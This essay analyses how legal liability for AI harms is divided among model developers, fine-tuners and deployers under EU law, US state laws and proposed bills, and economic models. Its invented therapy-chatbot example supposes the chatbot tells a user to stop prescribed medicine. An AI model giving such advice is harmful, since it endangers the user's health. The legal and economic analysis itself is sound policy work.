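Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compare rules for AI developers with rules for the companies that modify their models. If modifiers had duties of their own, a regulator could act directly against one that has made a model dangerous, without waiting for the developer. Careful fine-tuners would also know what they have to do. If the law binds only the developer, the developer could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on data that the parent may not use. This would be liability arbitrage under the working test, because the subsidiary would have no purpose if both companies had the same duties.

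Regulating companies that modify AI models has considerable drawbacks. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others, and that the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. A regulator could not examine them all. Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, which might leave the market to the large developers or ignore the rules. Many fine-tuners also lack the access they need to find out what problems their changes have caused, particularly if they work through an API.

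Regulating only developers also has drawbacks. A developer that must answer for every modification might ban modifications or keep customers' conversations for long periods to check on them.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and with rules that make developers account for foreseeable modifications. If that proves insufficient, they would require some modifiers of already regulated models to register and show that the modified model is still acceptably safe. This would apply to modifiers who knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had other reason to believe that their change could create unacceptable risks.

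This fits the danger better than a computing threshold because it depends on what the modifier did to the model. But it would miss a company that weakens safeguards by accident and has no reason to suspect it. Williams and colleagues also found few verifiable cases of real harm from modified models, which supports their gradual approach. However, it is often hard to tell whether someone modified the model behind a harmful image or text.

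### Who pays under the revised Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive, which replaces EU rules from 1985, matters more to an injured patient. Liability is strict, so the patient has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. The new directive counts software as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, a question on which American judges disagree.

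A manufacturer is any company that makes a product, has another company make it, or sells it under its own name. A company is also a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market, or if it makes a defective component that the main manufacturer built into its product. If the medical app omits an allergy, the patient could therefore sue the app's maker, the fine-tuner and the model's developer.

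Each company has defences. A component maker is not liable if the fault lay in the design of the finished product, so the developer could argue that the app should have checked allergies against the patient's file. The fine-tuner could argue that the defect was in a part of the model it had not changed. The patient doesn't have to settle these arguments before suing, because companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. The patient can sue any of them for the full amount, and that company can then seek recourse against the others.

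The directive also covers some of the structures that leave American victims without a solvent defendant. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, and failing those, the company that stored and shipped the product. If the customer-facing company has no money, the injured person can claim from the component makers. If nobody who is liable can pay, the directive lets countries compensate victims from a public scheme but doesn't require them to.

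Companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to the injured person. They can still agree on who ultimately bears the cost, so an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's terms would work between the developer and the app's maker.

A special rule protects small software companies. Suppose the app's maker pays a patient €1 million, and a ten-person fine-tuner was responsible for 30% of the loss. The maker could normally recover €300,000 from the fine-tuner. But it recovers nothing if the fine-tuner qualified as a small business when it put its model on the market and the maker had waived its right to recover in their contract. The waiver doesn't bind the patient, who could still claim the full €1 million from the fine-tuner. Germany's and Slovakia's drafts left this rule out, according to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026). The German government considered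 it unnecessary because companies can already waive such rights under ordinary contract law.

Claimants can prove their case more easily than under the old rules. According to Covington, a court can presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form, which should help a patient who can't tell which of three companies caused the error.

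Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise while the product is under their control, for example because they failed to supply a security update. A developer that serves its model through an API therefore keeps much more responsibility than one that released the weights. The directive ties liability to control more closely than the AI Act does, though this may also encourage developers to give up control. It doesn't cover open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity.

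The directive's biggest limit is that it does not cover purely financial losses, only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells such an agent under its own brand would be strictly liable if the agent injured someone, but not if it lost their savings. An applicant like Derek Mobley would also get nothing under the directive if hiring software wrongly rejected them.

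The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back.

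### How far the member states have got

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece. According to the governing coalition's statement *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the Bundestag has since passed Germany's law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) tells German consumers to expect the new rules from 9 December.

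The delay matters because a directive binds governments. Someone injured in a country that has missed the deadline generally can't sue a company under the directive and may have to rely on the old national law until the new one passes.

Products already on sale stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring them under the new ones. Most AI products are updated often, so developers probably can't rely on the old rules for many years.

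National laws will also differ. Most of the countries in Covington's survey keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale, but Finland's draft does not. An AI developer might well argue that a model's strange behaviour was scientifically unpredictable, so the same claim could succeed in Finland and fail in Germany.

### The United States

American law has no equivalent of either European regime. State courts apply general rules on negligence and defective products, and legislatures have added pieces.

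California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers every company in the chain but doesn't divide responsibility among them. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault, as when an app's maker blames the AI's developer.

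Colorado came closer to the European approach. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Anyone who intentionally and substantially modified a system counted as a developer. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. Under the new act, developers will have to give deployers documentation, and deployers will have to notify people, explain unfavourable decisions and offer human review. Both acts leave enforcement to the state attorney general, so neither gives a rejected applicant a new right to sue.

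The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability and require foreign developers to have a US agent who can receive lawsuits. These provisions resemble the EU directive, but the bill is only a proposal.

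The White House, by contrast, has tried to limit state AI laws. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, President Trump signed an executive order that December setting up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. It also proposed barring states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Depending on its wording, such a rule could protect a developer that knew a customer was breaking the law and could have stopped it.

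### One fine-tuned product under each law

Suppose a developer licenses its model's weights to a medical AI company, which fine-tunes the model with 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the amount that would make the company a provider. A third company sells, under its own name, an app that uses the fine-tuned model to warn doctors about drug allergies. The app misses an allergy and a patient has a severe reaction. Colorado's law would probably not apply, because it covers decisions about access to services. The other laws divide responsibility as follows.

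| | Developer | Fine-tuner | App's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | Provider | None, since its changes are too small | None |
| AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | Supplier; must agree what information to provide | Supplier; must agree what information to provide | Provider, if the app is a medical device that needs an independent check |
| Product Liability Directive | Liable if the model was defective | Liable if its version was defective | Liable if the app was defective |
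| California's AB 316 | Can't blame the AI's autonomy | Can't blame the AI's autonomy | Can't blame the AI's autonomy |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Liable for defective design or poor warnings | Probably liable as a developer | Liable as a developer if it substantially modified or misused the model |

The AI Act usually assigns each set of duties to one company, and under Article 25 a new provider replaces the old one. This makes compliance manageable because regulators know whom to ask, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid the role. Under the Product Liability Directive, a new manufacturer becomes liable alongside the existing ones, so a developer gains much less from having another company become the manufacturer.

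### Choosing a legal category

The simplest way for a company to influence its status under the AI Act is to describe its product differently. If the app's maker markets it only for taking notes, it may not be a medical device. A clinic that then relies on it for allergy warnings might become the provider under the rule on changed purposes, although the clinic is the party least able to carry out a conformity assessment. A provider can also classify its own system as preparatory to a listed high-risk decision, though Schnurr notes that authorities can overrule this. The product's description is less useful against a patient's claim, because under the directive a court considers how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, and doctors reading medical notes can be expected to look for allergies.

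A company could also split the fine-tuning between two firms. If each used a fifth of the original computing power, they would exceed the one-third threshold together but not individually. Using a subsidiary would be riskier, because the Commission's guidelines apply to modifiers that are distinct from the original developer and not acting on its behalf. A subsidiary that followed its parent's instructions might not count as separate. The Commission could also treat the two firms' work as one modification if they had planned it together, because the computing threshold is only an indicator. Regulators would need evidence of the companies' dealings, as the states did when they pursued CashCall.

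A developer can also clearly and unequivocally bar customers from distributing its model in the EU. If a customer still puts the model in a product sold there, the customer becomes the model's provider. It must then document how the model was trained, which it probably can't do because it didn't train it. The developer might also cite the ban as a defense against an injured person's claim, since under the directive a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it did not put the product on the market. Courts would have to decide whether that defense works for a developer that kept collecting API fees from a customer it knew was selling in Europe.

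## Would a true-lender test work for AI?

A true-lender test could help a court expose an AI deployer that is only a front, but it would be a poor general rule for assigning liability. Courts developed the lending tests to find one lender hiding behind another. Most AI injuries will probably involve several genuine companies, and the one closest to the victim may have too little money to cover the harm. No published work appears to have applied the lending tests to AI products in any detail, so the versions below are proposals that no court has tried.

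### The tests as questions about a product

| Lending test | What a court would ask about an AI product | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predominant economic interest | Which company takes most of the money the product earns and loses most if it fails? | Revenue splits, investments, indemnities, insurance |
| Totality of the circumstances | Which company designed the product, wrote its instructions, put its name on it and runs it? | System prompts, launch approvals, complaint records |
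| Dummy lender | Was the named deployer a front from the start, with no money or decisions of its own? | Bank records, staff lists, any proposal the deployer refused |

The economic test is easy to apply to a loan, because a company's share of the receivables is also its share of the payments and losses, whichever company a court later calls the lender. With an AI product, the largest loss may be the damages the court awards, and a judge can't decide who is liable by asking who will bear those damages. The judge would have to look at losses that don't depend on the ruling, such as the money each company has invested in the product, and at the claims each has promised to cover.

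In AI contracts, the customer usually makes those promises to the supplier. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* gives the example of Docker, a software company whose customers must defend it against outsiders' claims over what AI agents do.

A deployer's promise to indemnify is only weak evidence that the deployer is independent, because a company with little money can promise more than it could pay. A promise to indemnify the deployer, like CashCall's to Western Sky, would be a much stronger sign that the deployer is a front.

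A court applying the dummy-lender test must decide which date to examine. California judges consider a loan as it stood on the day the parties made it, and this certainty helps banks sell loans. An AI product has no such fixed date. Ramakrishnan describes the release of a hosted model as a continuous process, in which the developer keeps updating the model and monitoring its use. A deployer might be a real business at launch and a shell a year later, after its staff have moved to the developer. Since nobody needs to resell a chatbot conversation to investors, a court would lose little by considering the arrangement as it stood when the harm occurred.

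### An invented therapy chatbot

Suppose a therapy chatbot earns $100 a year from each of its 100,000 users. The developer of the underlying model gets $15, a company that fine-tuned it on counselling sessions gets $25, and the deployer keeps $60. The deployer chose the product's name, wrote its instructions and answers complaints. It has $2 million in assets and no insurance for AI claims. The chatbot tells a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and a court values the resulting injury at $5 million.

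All three tests point to the deployer, because it takes most of the revenue, designed and runs the product, and is plainly not a front. That describes the business fairly, but it doesn't help the injured user, who can collect only $2 million from the deployer.

Now suppose the developer takes $70, the fine-tuner $20 and the deployer $10. The developer also writes the chatbot's instructions and lends its brand. The deployer still has $2 million, pays for the launch, signs up users and handles their complaints.

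| | Original facts | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Predominant economic interest | Deployer, with 60% of revenue | Developer, with 70% of revenue |
| Totality of the circumstances | Deployer | Developer |
| Dummy deployer | Deployer is genuine | Deployer is probably genuine |
| What the user collects if only the company identified has to pay | $2 million | $5 million under the first two tests, $2 million under the last |

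The dummy test gives the same result on both sets of facts because the deployer still does some real work. Its 10% share is at least twice what FinWise kept, and FinWise passed easily. The deployer would fail only if, like Gudmundsen, who signed the false note in *Janisse*, it supplied just its name on the contract while the developer paid for the launch and made every decision.

The economic test has a different weakness, because its result can change even when nobody's role does. Developers usually charge for use rather than take a percentage of sales. If, on the original facts, the deployer halved its price to $50 to attract users while the others' fees stayed at $15 and $25, the deployer would keep $10 and the fine-tuner would take half the revenue. A court would have to distinguish a fee for a component from a stake in the product's success.

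Measuring profit would help, but it may still leave no company with a majority. If the deployer spends $52 of its original $60 on advertising and staff, the fine-tuner spends $15 and the developer spends $5, their profits are $8, $10 and $10. Lending courts seldom face this problem because when only two companies share a loan, one nearly always has the larger part.

Companies could also take their share less visibly, through investments, licence fees or cloud computing bills. Google held a convertible note in Character Technologies while supplying its computing. To cover such arrangements, an AI version of the test would need the word "indirectly", which the Illinois and Washington statutes include.

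The fine-tuner is not the main target for liability on either set of facts, yet fine-tuning on its counselling sessions may have taught the chatbot to distrust medication. Zhang (2026) argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model when it can change what the model does and how risky it is. Zhang would base liability on each company's ability to control the relevant risk, which would bring in the fine-tuner however little it earned.

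### The best argument for model suppliers

A developer defending itself in the chatbot case could cite the footnote about FICO scores in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's OppFi decision. The company that produces the scores is not the lender, and the developer could likewise argue that it only supplied a model, which the deployer decided to use for therapy.

People in lending already apply this reasoning to AI. The magazine Global Finance quotes Naeem Siddiqi, a credit-risk expert who advises the software company SAS, as saying that AI is just a tool. If a language model gets a number wrong or uses an applicant's race, he says, "then the lender is liable".

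The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* argues that if the supplier could be sued, regulators and investors would be tempted to pursue it because it is better known and seems able to pay, so it would regularly cover losses from its users' violations. This argument is strong when the user is a stockbroker with a licence, legal duties and money, but weaker when the user is a start-up with $2 million, because the injured person may have nobody else to collect from.

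The footnote works best when a model's output informs someone else's decision. A bank chooses the FICO score it will accept, also considers the applicant's income, and can refuse the loan. FinWise could refuse OppFi's applicants too, and its former chief risk officer testified that loans failing the bank's filter at one stage went into a queue for several people to review.

Suppose three clinics use the same therapy model. At the first, the model gives therapists a risk score for each patient and the therapists decide what to do, so it is close to a FICO score. At the second, the model drafts replies that a therapist edits. The comparison to a score still holds if the therapist reads each draft properly, but not if the therapist has 300 to approve in a morning. At the third, the model talks to patients directly, and no one makes a decision before the patient reads its reply. An AI agent that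 can cancel prescriptions would be even less like a score, because it would both make the decision and carry it out.

It would therefore help a developer relying on the footnote to show that someone else could have stopped the harmful output and had stopped other harmful outputs. FinWise could point to the loans it had rejected, and a deployer might keep a similar record of replies that its own filter blocked. Checking the filter's decisions would be harder, though, because deciding whether a reply is safe for a distressed person takes more judgement than comparing an income with a minimum.

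Even when the comparison holds, it protects a supplier less in an injury case than in a usury case, because it establishes only that the supplier is not the lender. An injured user can argue that the developer was careless or sold a defective component without proving that it was the true deployer, much as a driver can sue the maker of faulty brakes without claiming that it built the car.

### Several companies can be liable at once

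An interest cap applies to the lender, so the court has to decide which company that is. If OppFi had been the true lender, FinWise would not have been. A court hearing an injury claim doesn't need to choose just one company. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes the ruling that let Megan Garcia sue Google as a sign that plaintiffs could bring the whole AI supply chain into court.

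A finding that the developer was the true deployer should therefore add a defendant without releasing the company that dealt with the user. Otherwise that company could escape liability by proving that it had done little. The two companies might also delay the user's claim for years by arguing over which of them was the true deployer.

The companies have a limited view of one another, which is another reason not to look for a single responsible company. Reed and colleagues argue that placing the full burden on one party makes it liable for things it neither knows about nor controls.

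As Ramakrishnan explains, product liability law can already cover everyone who sells or distributes a defective product, including wholesalers and retailers. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a hoverboard that another company had sold through its site. The court considered whether Amazon could help make the product safer or pressure its manufacturer, whether Amazon might be the only seller the victim could reach, and whether it could spread the cost among the companies in the chain.

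These considerations suit the therapy chatbot better than a search for the true deployer. The developer can improve the model, threaten to withdraw it, and build the cost of claims into its prices, and it may be the only company with enough money to pay them. But a rule covering every distributor could go too far. Ramakrishnan imagines a hobbyist who downloads a free model and uses it in a small public app. If courts applied strict product liability to developers that give models away, they would logically have to apply it to the hobbyist too, unless they made an exception.

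### A deployer has no exemption to rent out

OppFi needed FinWise for its exemption, but an AI deployer seldom has an exemption to offer. It owes its users at least the ordinary duties of care, and often has more duties than the developer. Instead, the developer can benefit from a deployer that stands between it and the victim, or that has too little money to pay damages.

Small AI companies often lack money. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case of judgment-proof companies, because the providers are often early-stage businesses with limited funds. It cites the economist Steven Shavell's argument that a company disregards any liability beyond the value of its assets.

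Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the chatbot causes one $5 million injury, and a team of human counsellors would halve that chance for $150,000 a year. The team would prevent an average of $250,000 of harm a year, so it would be worth hiring. But the deployer can lose at most $2 million, so the team would save it an average of only $100,000 a year, and it would be cheaper for the deployer to take the risk.

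Making the developer liable as well solves this problem only if the developer can pay. Almost any leading developer could pay for an injury the size of the one in the example, but after a disaster the true deployer might also be unable to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers a sudden liability of $20 billion and finds it very implausible that America's largest listed companies would be unable to pay, but entirely plausible that many AI start-ups would be.

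In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause $200 billion of harm. Safety measures costing $10 million would cut the chance of that harm to 1%, and measures costing $200 million would cut it to 0.1%. If the developer were liable regardless of how careful it had been, spending the extra $190 million would reduce its expected liability by $45 million, although it would reduce expected harm by $1.8 billion. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers a negligence standard for these risks, because a developer that takes the stronger measures has a chance of owing nothing.

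The lending tests would fit better if a company did rely on another organization's legal exemption, such as the one for non-commercial open-source software in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. For example, a company might pay a non-profit to release a model free of charge because the model's popularity brings customers to the company's paid tools. If a downloaded copy then injured someone, a court could reasonably ask almost the same questions as in a rent-a-bank case: who paid for the model, who profited from its release and whether the non-profit made any real decisions.

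### Developers with no revenue and no control

Without a sham of that kind, the tests would do little to hold developers of open-weight models liable. A developer that publishes its weights for free takes none of the chatbot's revenue. It doesn't write the instructions or run the product, and the deployer isn't its front. It wouldn't be liable under any of the three tests, even if it had released the model without basic safety checks.

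Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a business builds an agent on an open model hosted in the cloud, the agent harms another company, and it is unclear who should pay. Under the lending tests, the business that built the agent would nearly always be liable. That is reasonable if the business gave the agent too much access, but much less so if a flaw in the model caused the harm.

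Treating the model as the developer's legal agent doesn't help either. Ramakrishnan argues that a downloaded model no longer acts on the developer's behalf, and compares it to a young person who gets job training from a charity and later does wrong while working for someone else. The developer could still be liable for its own carelessness, such as publishing a model without training it to avoid harmful answers. Ramakrishnan is less sure that the developer should be liable if someone else has removed the model's safeguards.

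The essay *Responsibility follows control* takes a similar approach, looking at who controlled each choice that made the harm possible. The developer trained and tested the model and decided how to release it. The company that built the product decided which data and tools the model could use, and whether a person had to approve its actions. For open weights, this works better than asking who controls the model today, because the developer had full control of the weights when it published them.

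### If control creates liability, developers may avoid control

A test that counts control against a developer gives it a reason to take less control. Under the totality test, the developer in the changed example is responsible partly because it wrote the chatbot's instructions. Its lawyers might advise it to let the deployer write them next time, even if the developer's instructions would be safer.

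Employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, but not for those of independent contractors, whom they control less closely. *Beyond Master-Servant* (Arlen and MacLeod, 2005) argues that this rule discourages organisations from supervising their workers, even when supervision is an efficient way to prevent harm, and encourages them to hire contractors who can't pay damages. A developer that sells through thinly funded deployers and avoids monitoring them would be responding to the same incentives.

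The chatbot example shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose the developer could halve the 10% chance of a $5 million injury by spending $20,000 a year to scan conversations for signs of danger. Suppose also that the deployer's $2 million goes towards any award first, so a liable developer would owe the other $3 million.

| Developer's average yearly cost | Without scanning | With scanning |
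|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it exercises control by scanning | $0 | $170,000 |
| Liable whether or not it scans | $300,000 | $170,000 |

The developer saves $170,000 a year by not scanning under the first rule and $130,000 by scanning under the second. The deployer would behave the same way under both, so the difference comes entirely from whether the developer can avoid liability by staying ignorant.

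The dummy-lender test has a milder version of this problem, since it rewards a non-bank for giving the bank real work. An AI version might likewise lead developers to choose deployers that write their own instructions and employ their own safety staff. That would be an improvement, but developers could still end up doing less safety work themselves. Fast Company Middle East compares AI to food supply. If only restaurants had to meet a safety standard, their suppliers might relax their own checks, expecting the restaurants to catch any problem.

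Developers can also give up control altogether by publishing a model's weights. Ramakrishnan notes that an API can log what people do with a model, while victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to prove that a particular downloaded model was involved. Victims can more easily prove a case against a developer that kept records, so developers may face less liability if they publish the weights, which is the riskier kind of release. A negligence rule would partly offset this advantage, because publishing weights without a good reason can itself be careless.

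### A duty that cannot be delegated

The law can reduce these incentives by giving the developer non-delegable duties. A company with such a duty may hire others to do the work, but remains liable if they do it badly. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), California's supreme court applied this rule to a driver whose brakes had failed after a mechanic repaired them carelessly. The driver had done nothing wrong, but was still liable to the person she hit, and could seek reimbursement from the mechanic.

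Banking regulators follow much the same principle. According to Shumaker's *Who Owns the Compliance Failure?*, regulators issued consent orders against seven banks with fintech partners between 2022 and 2025, and each bank bore the regulatory consequences regardless of its contract terms. The principle is also more common elsewhere than many people assume. Van Loo's *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (2020) calls the belief that companies escape liability by outsourcing or creating subsidiaries incomplete.

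A developer's duties might be to test its model, check customers' identities, tell them about known weaknesses, watch for serious danger on its own servers and act on warnings. It could ask the chatbot's deployer to do some of this, and could still demand repayment from the deployer under their contract. But it couldn't use the deployer's promise as a defense against the injured user. Liability would depend on what the developer was in a position to do, so doing less would not reduce its liability.

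A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, uses a related idea. When deciding whether one of the most advanced models is defective, a court would consider whether its control mechanisms, safety measures and pre-release testing were adequate, so weak control would count against the developer. The bill is only a proposal, and because it concerns defects in the model, it would not by itself cover every failure to supervise a customer.

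Ramakrishnan gives a reason why defect claims are not enough. If a developer relies on employees to review suspicious use and they miss something obvious, the model may have worked as intended. A claim about the model's design would probably fail, but a negligence claim over the monitoring could succeed. A non-delegable duty to monitor would stop the developer from avoiding the negligence claim by hiring a contractor to do the reviewing.

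The duty needs limits, because if it covered everything a deployer did, a developer would in effect insure thousands of businesses it knows little about. In the chatbot example, the developer could reasonably be expected to notice that a deployer was running a therapy service on its servers and to ask about safeguards, but not to know whether the deployer's counsellors were answering the phone.

Monitoring a therapy service also intrudes on its users, who may not want a second company reading what they tell it. Access to conversations can create legal risk too, as shown by the ruling that let callers sue Google over its customer-service AI. Automatic scanning, with people reviewing only the conversations it flags, would reduce the intrusion but not remove it. Users should at least know that their conversations are monitored.

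A non-delegable duty does less to solve the problem of evidence. A developer's safety research can still be used against it, as Google's was in Garcia's case, and may support a claim for punitive damages. A developer that skipped the tests would breach its duty, but the victim would first have to find out that it had skipped them. Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule can fully correct this, and argues that, before anyone is hurt, government bodies or independent experts should check what developers have investigated.

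## How should liability be divided between developer, fine-tuner and deployer?

If every company in an AI supply chain could pay damages and bargain cheaply with the others, it would matter much less which one the law made liable, because they would use contracts to shift the loss to whichever company could prevent the harm most cheaply. The choice of who is liable matters most when one company is judgment-proof or beyond the victim's reach, and proposals for dividing liability differ mainly in how they deal with that case.

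### When contracts can do the work

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining were free, the parties would agree on the efficient outcome whoever was liable, but he stressed that real bargaining is costly. Suppose a fault in a foundation model has a 2% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm through one deployer's app. The developer could cut that chance to 1% by spending $100,000 a year on extra testing. The testing is worth doing because it would prevent an average of $200,000 of harm a year.

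If the law makes the deployer liable and the deployer can pay, the deployer would gain by offering the developer up to $200,000 for the testing, and the developer would accept anything above $100,000. If the law makes the developer liable instead, the developer will do the tests. The testing happens either way, and the rule affects only which company bears the cost.

The bargain can fail even between solvent companies. The deployer has to know that the testing is possible and negotiate for it, but most deployers accept standard terms. One round of testing may also protect many of the developer's customers. If ten deployers would each gain $20,000 from testing that costs $100,000, they should be willing to split the cost, but each would gain more if the other nine paid. A developer can get round this by testing anyway and charging everyone more, if customers can tell a safer model from a less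 safe one.

Now suppose the single deployer has $2 million in assets and no insurance. Because it can't lose more than it has, a one-point cut in the chance of disaster is worth at most $20,000 to it, and it won't cover the developer's $100,000 testing cost. The therapy chatbot's deployer had the same reason to economise on its own counsellors. Here the lack of money also stops the deployer from buying a precaution that only another company can take. A developer liable for the whole $20 million would do the testing without negotiation.

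This is the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described in a 1986 article. He pointed out that such a company also has too little reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the payout would cover losses that its victims would otherwise have borne.

### Why fixed shares weaken care

Splitting the loss between the two companies looks like a way to make both of them careful, but fixed shares tend to do the opposite. Let H be the harm, d the drop in its probability that a precaution brings about, and c the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth taking when

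c < d × H

A company that will pay a fixed share s of any loss takes the precaution only when

c < s × d × H

If the developer's share is 30%, the testing saves it 30% × 1% × $20 million, or $60,000, so it won't spend $100,000 on it. It would skip any equally effective precaution that cost between $60,000 and $200,000, although each would prevent more harm than it cost. Raising its share to 60% would fix this decision, but the deployer's share would drop to 40% and it would have less reason to take precautions. Because the shares add up to 100%, no fixed split can make both companies act as if the whole loss were theirs.

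A fault standard avoids this by making each company's share depend on its own conduct. If the developer did the testing, it owes nothing. If it didn't, and the deployer was careful, it owes the full $20 million, so skipping the tests costs it an average of $400,000 a year. Some courts would charge it only for injuries the tests would have prevented, which lowers the average to $200,000 but doesn't change the developer's choice. The deployer has a similar reason to do its own checks, as long as it can pay the damages.

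This works only if courts find out that the developer skipped the tests. If victims could prove that in just one case in five, skipping the tests would cost the developer an average of $80,000 even under the stricter version, so the developer would skip them. A fault standard also gives no compensation to people hurt by a product that two careful companies made.

### What a duty on one company does to the other

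Companies also respond to each other's legal duties. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models an upstream company that brings a general-purpose model to some level of safety and a downstream company that can add more. Each company pays for the safety it adds, and its cost rises with the square of the amount added. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue in a proportion they agree beforehand. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the upstream model, the finished product or both.

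With equal costs and an equal revenue split, the model's formulas give these results. The numbers have no units, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Floor | Upstream adds | Downstream adds | Product's safety | Upstream's profit | Downstream's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, downstream only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00, downstream only | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
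| 0.50 upstream and 1.00 downstream | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe than the 0.50 it would have reached without one. The floor lets the upstream company stop investing, because the downstream company now has to make up the difference. The downstream company then does all the safety work for almost no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor has this effect whenever both companies get part of the revenue. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the upstream company takes a larger share.

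A floor above the unregulated level can't backfire in this way. A floor of 1.00 on the downstream company alone doubles the product's safety, but the upstream company can then leave its partner with no profit. Floors on both companies make the product equally safe and leave each company better off than with no rule. The companies could not achieve this through a simple promise, because the downstream company moves last and would gain by investing less than it had agreed.

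The model is better evidence about incentives than about liability, because nobody in it is injured or sues, the companies always comply, and either company can supply the same kind of safety. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer acknowledges that the work does not show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. The article gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The company adapting the AI can do clinical validation and monitor errors, but it can't easily find weaknesses that it inherited. If downstream safety work is a poor substitute for upstream work, an upstream company that cut back would do more damage than the model predicts.

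Liability also has one advantage over a floor. A company that has met a floor has no further legal reason to improve, but a solvent deployer that pays for every injury still has a reason to buy upstream safety. The backfiring result therefore applies most clearly to deployers that only need to comply with a standard and to those that can't pay for the injuries that occur.

A rule's effects can also pass along the supply chain through prices. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a developer that sells fine-tuning, and then access to the fine-tuned model, to two competing companies. Its real-world example is Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both fine-tuned OpenAI's models to build legal assistants. In the model, the developer sets its prices, then the two companies choose how much data to use for fine-tuning, and finally they set their own prices.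 More data makes a better product but requires more computing power from the developer and more preparation time from the two companies. Thomson Reuters, for example, reportedly spent 4,000 hours refining 30,000 legal questions.

In this model, stronger price competition, which a regulator might encourage by requiring clear prices, helps customers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. When both are cheap, thinner margins lead companies to cut fine-tuning so much that customers end up worse off. Computing subsidies are worth their cost only when computing and data preparation are cheap. Stronger competition on quality always helps customers, but it raises the developer's profit and lowers the downstream companies' profits.

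In Qian and colleagues' model, a higher fee for each use of an AI model makes downstream companies fine-tune less, because each customer is worth less to them. Expected damages of a few cents per use would work like such a fee, unless fine-tuning also made injuries rarer. Making only deployers liable could therefore discourage them from adapting a model in ways that improve it without visibly reducing claims. However, Qian and colleagues do not model a safety duty, and quality in their model is not the same as safety.

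### Six rules applied to the same loss

This example uses the same $20 million harm and $100,000 of testing as before, and assumes that victims can prove their claims. The developer can pay in full, the deployer has $2 million, and a court that divides responsibility would assign 30% to the developer and 70% to the deployer.

| Rule | Yearly gain to the developer from testing | Does it test? | What victims can collect |
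|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer alone is liable | At most $20,000, from the deployer | No | $2 million |
| Developer alone is liable | $200,000 | Yes | $20 million |
| Each owes only its own share | $60,000, plus at most $20,000 from the deployer | No | $8 million |
| Joint and several liability | $180,000 | Yes | $20 million |
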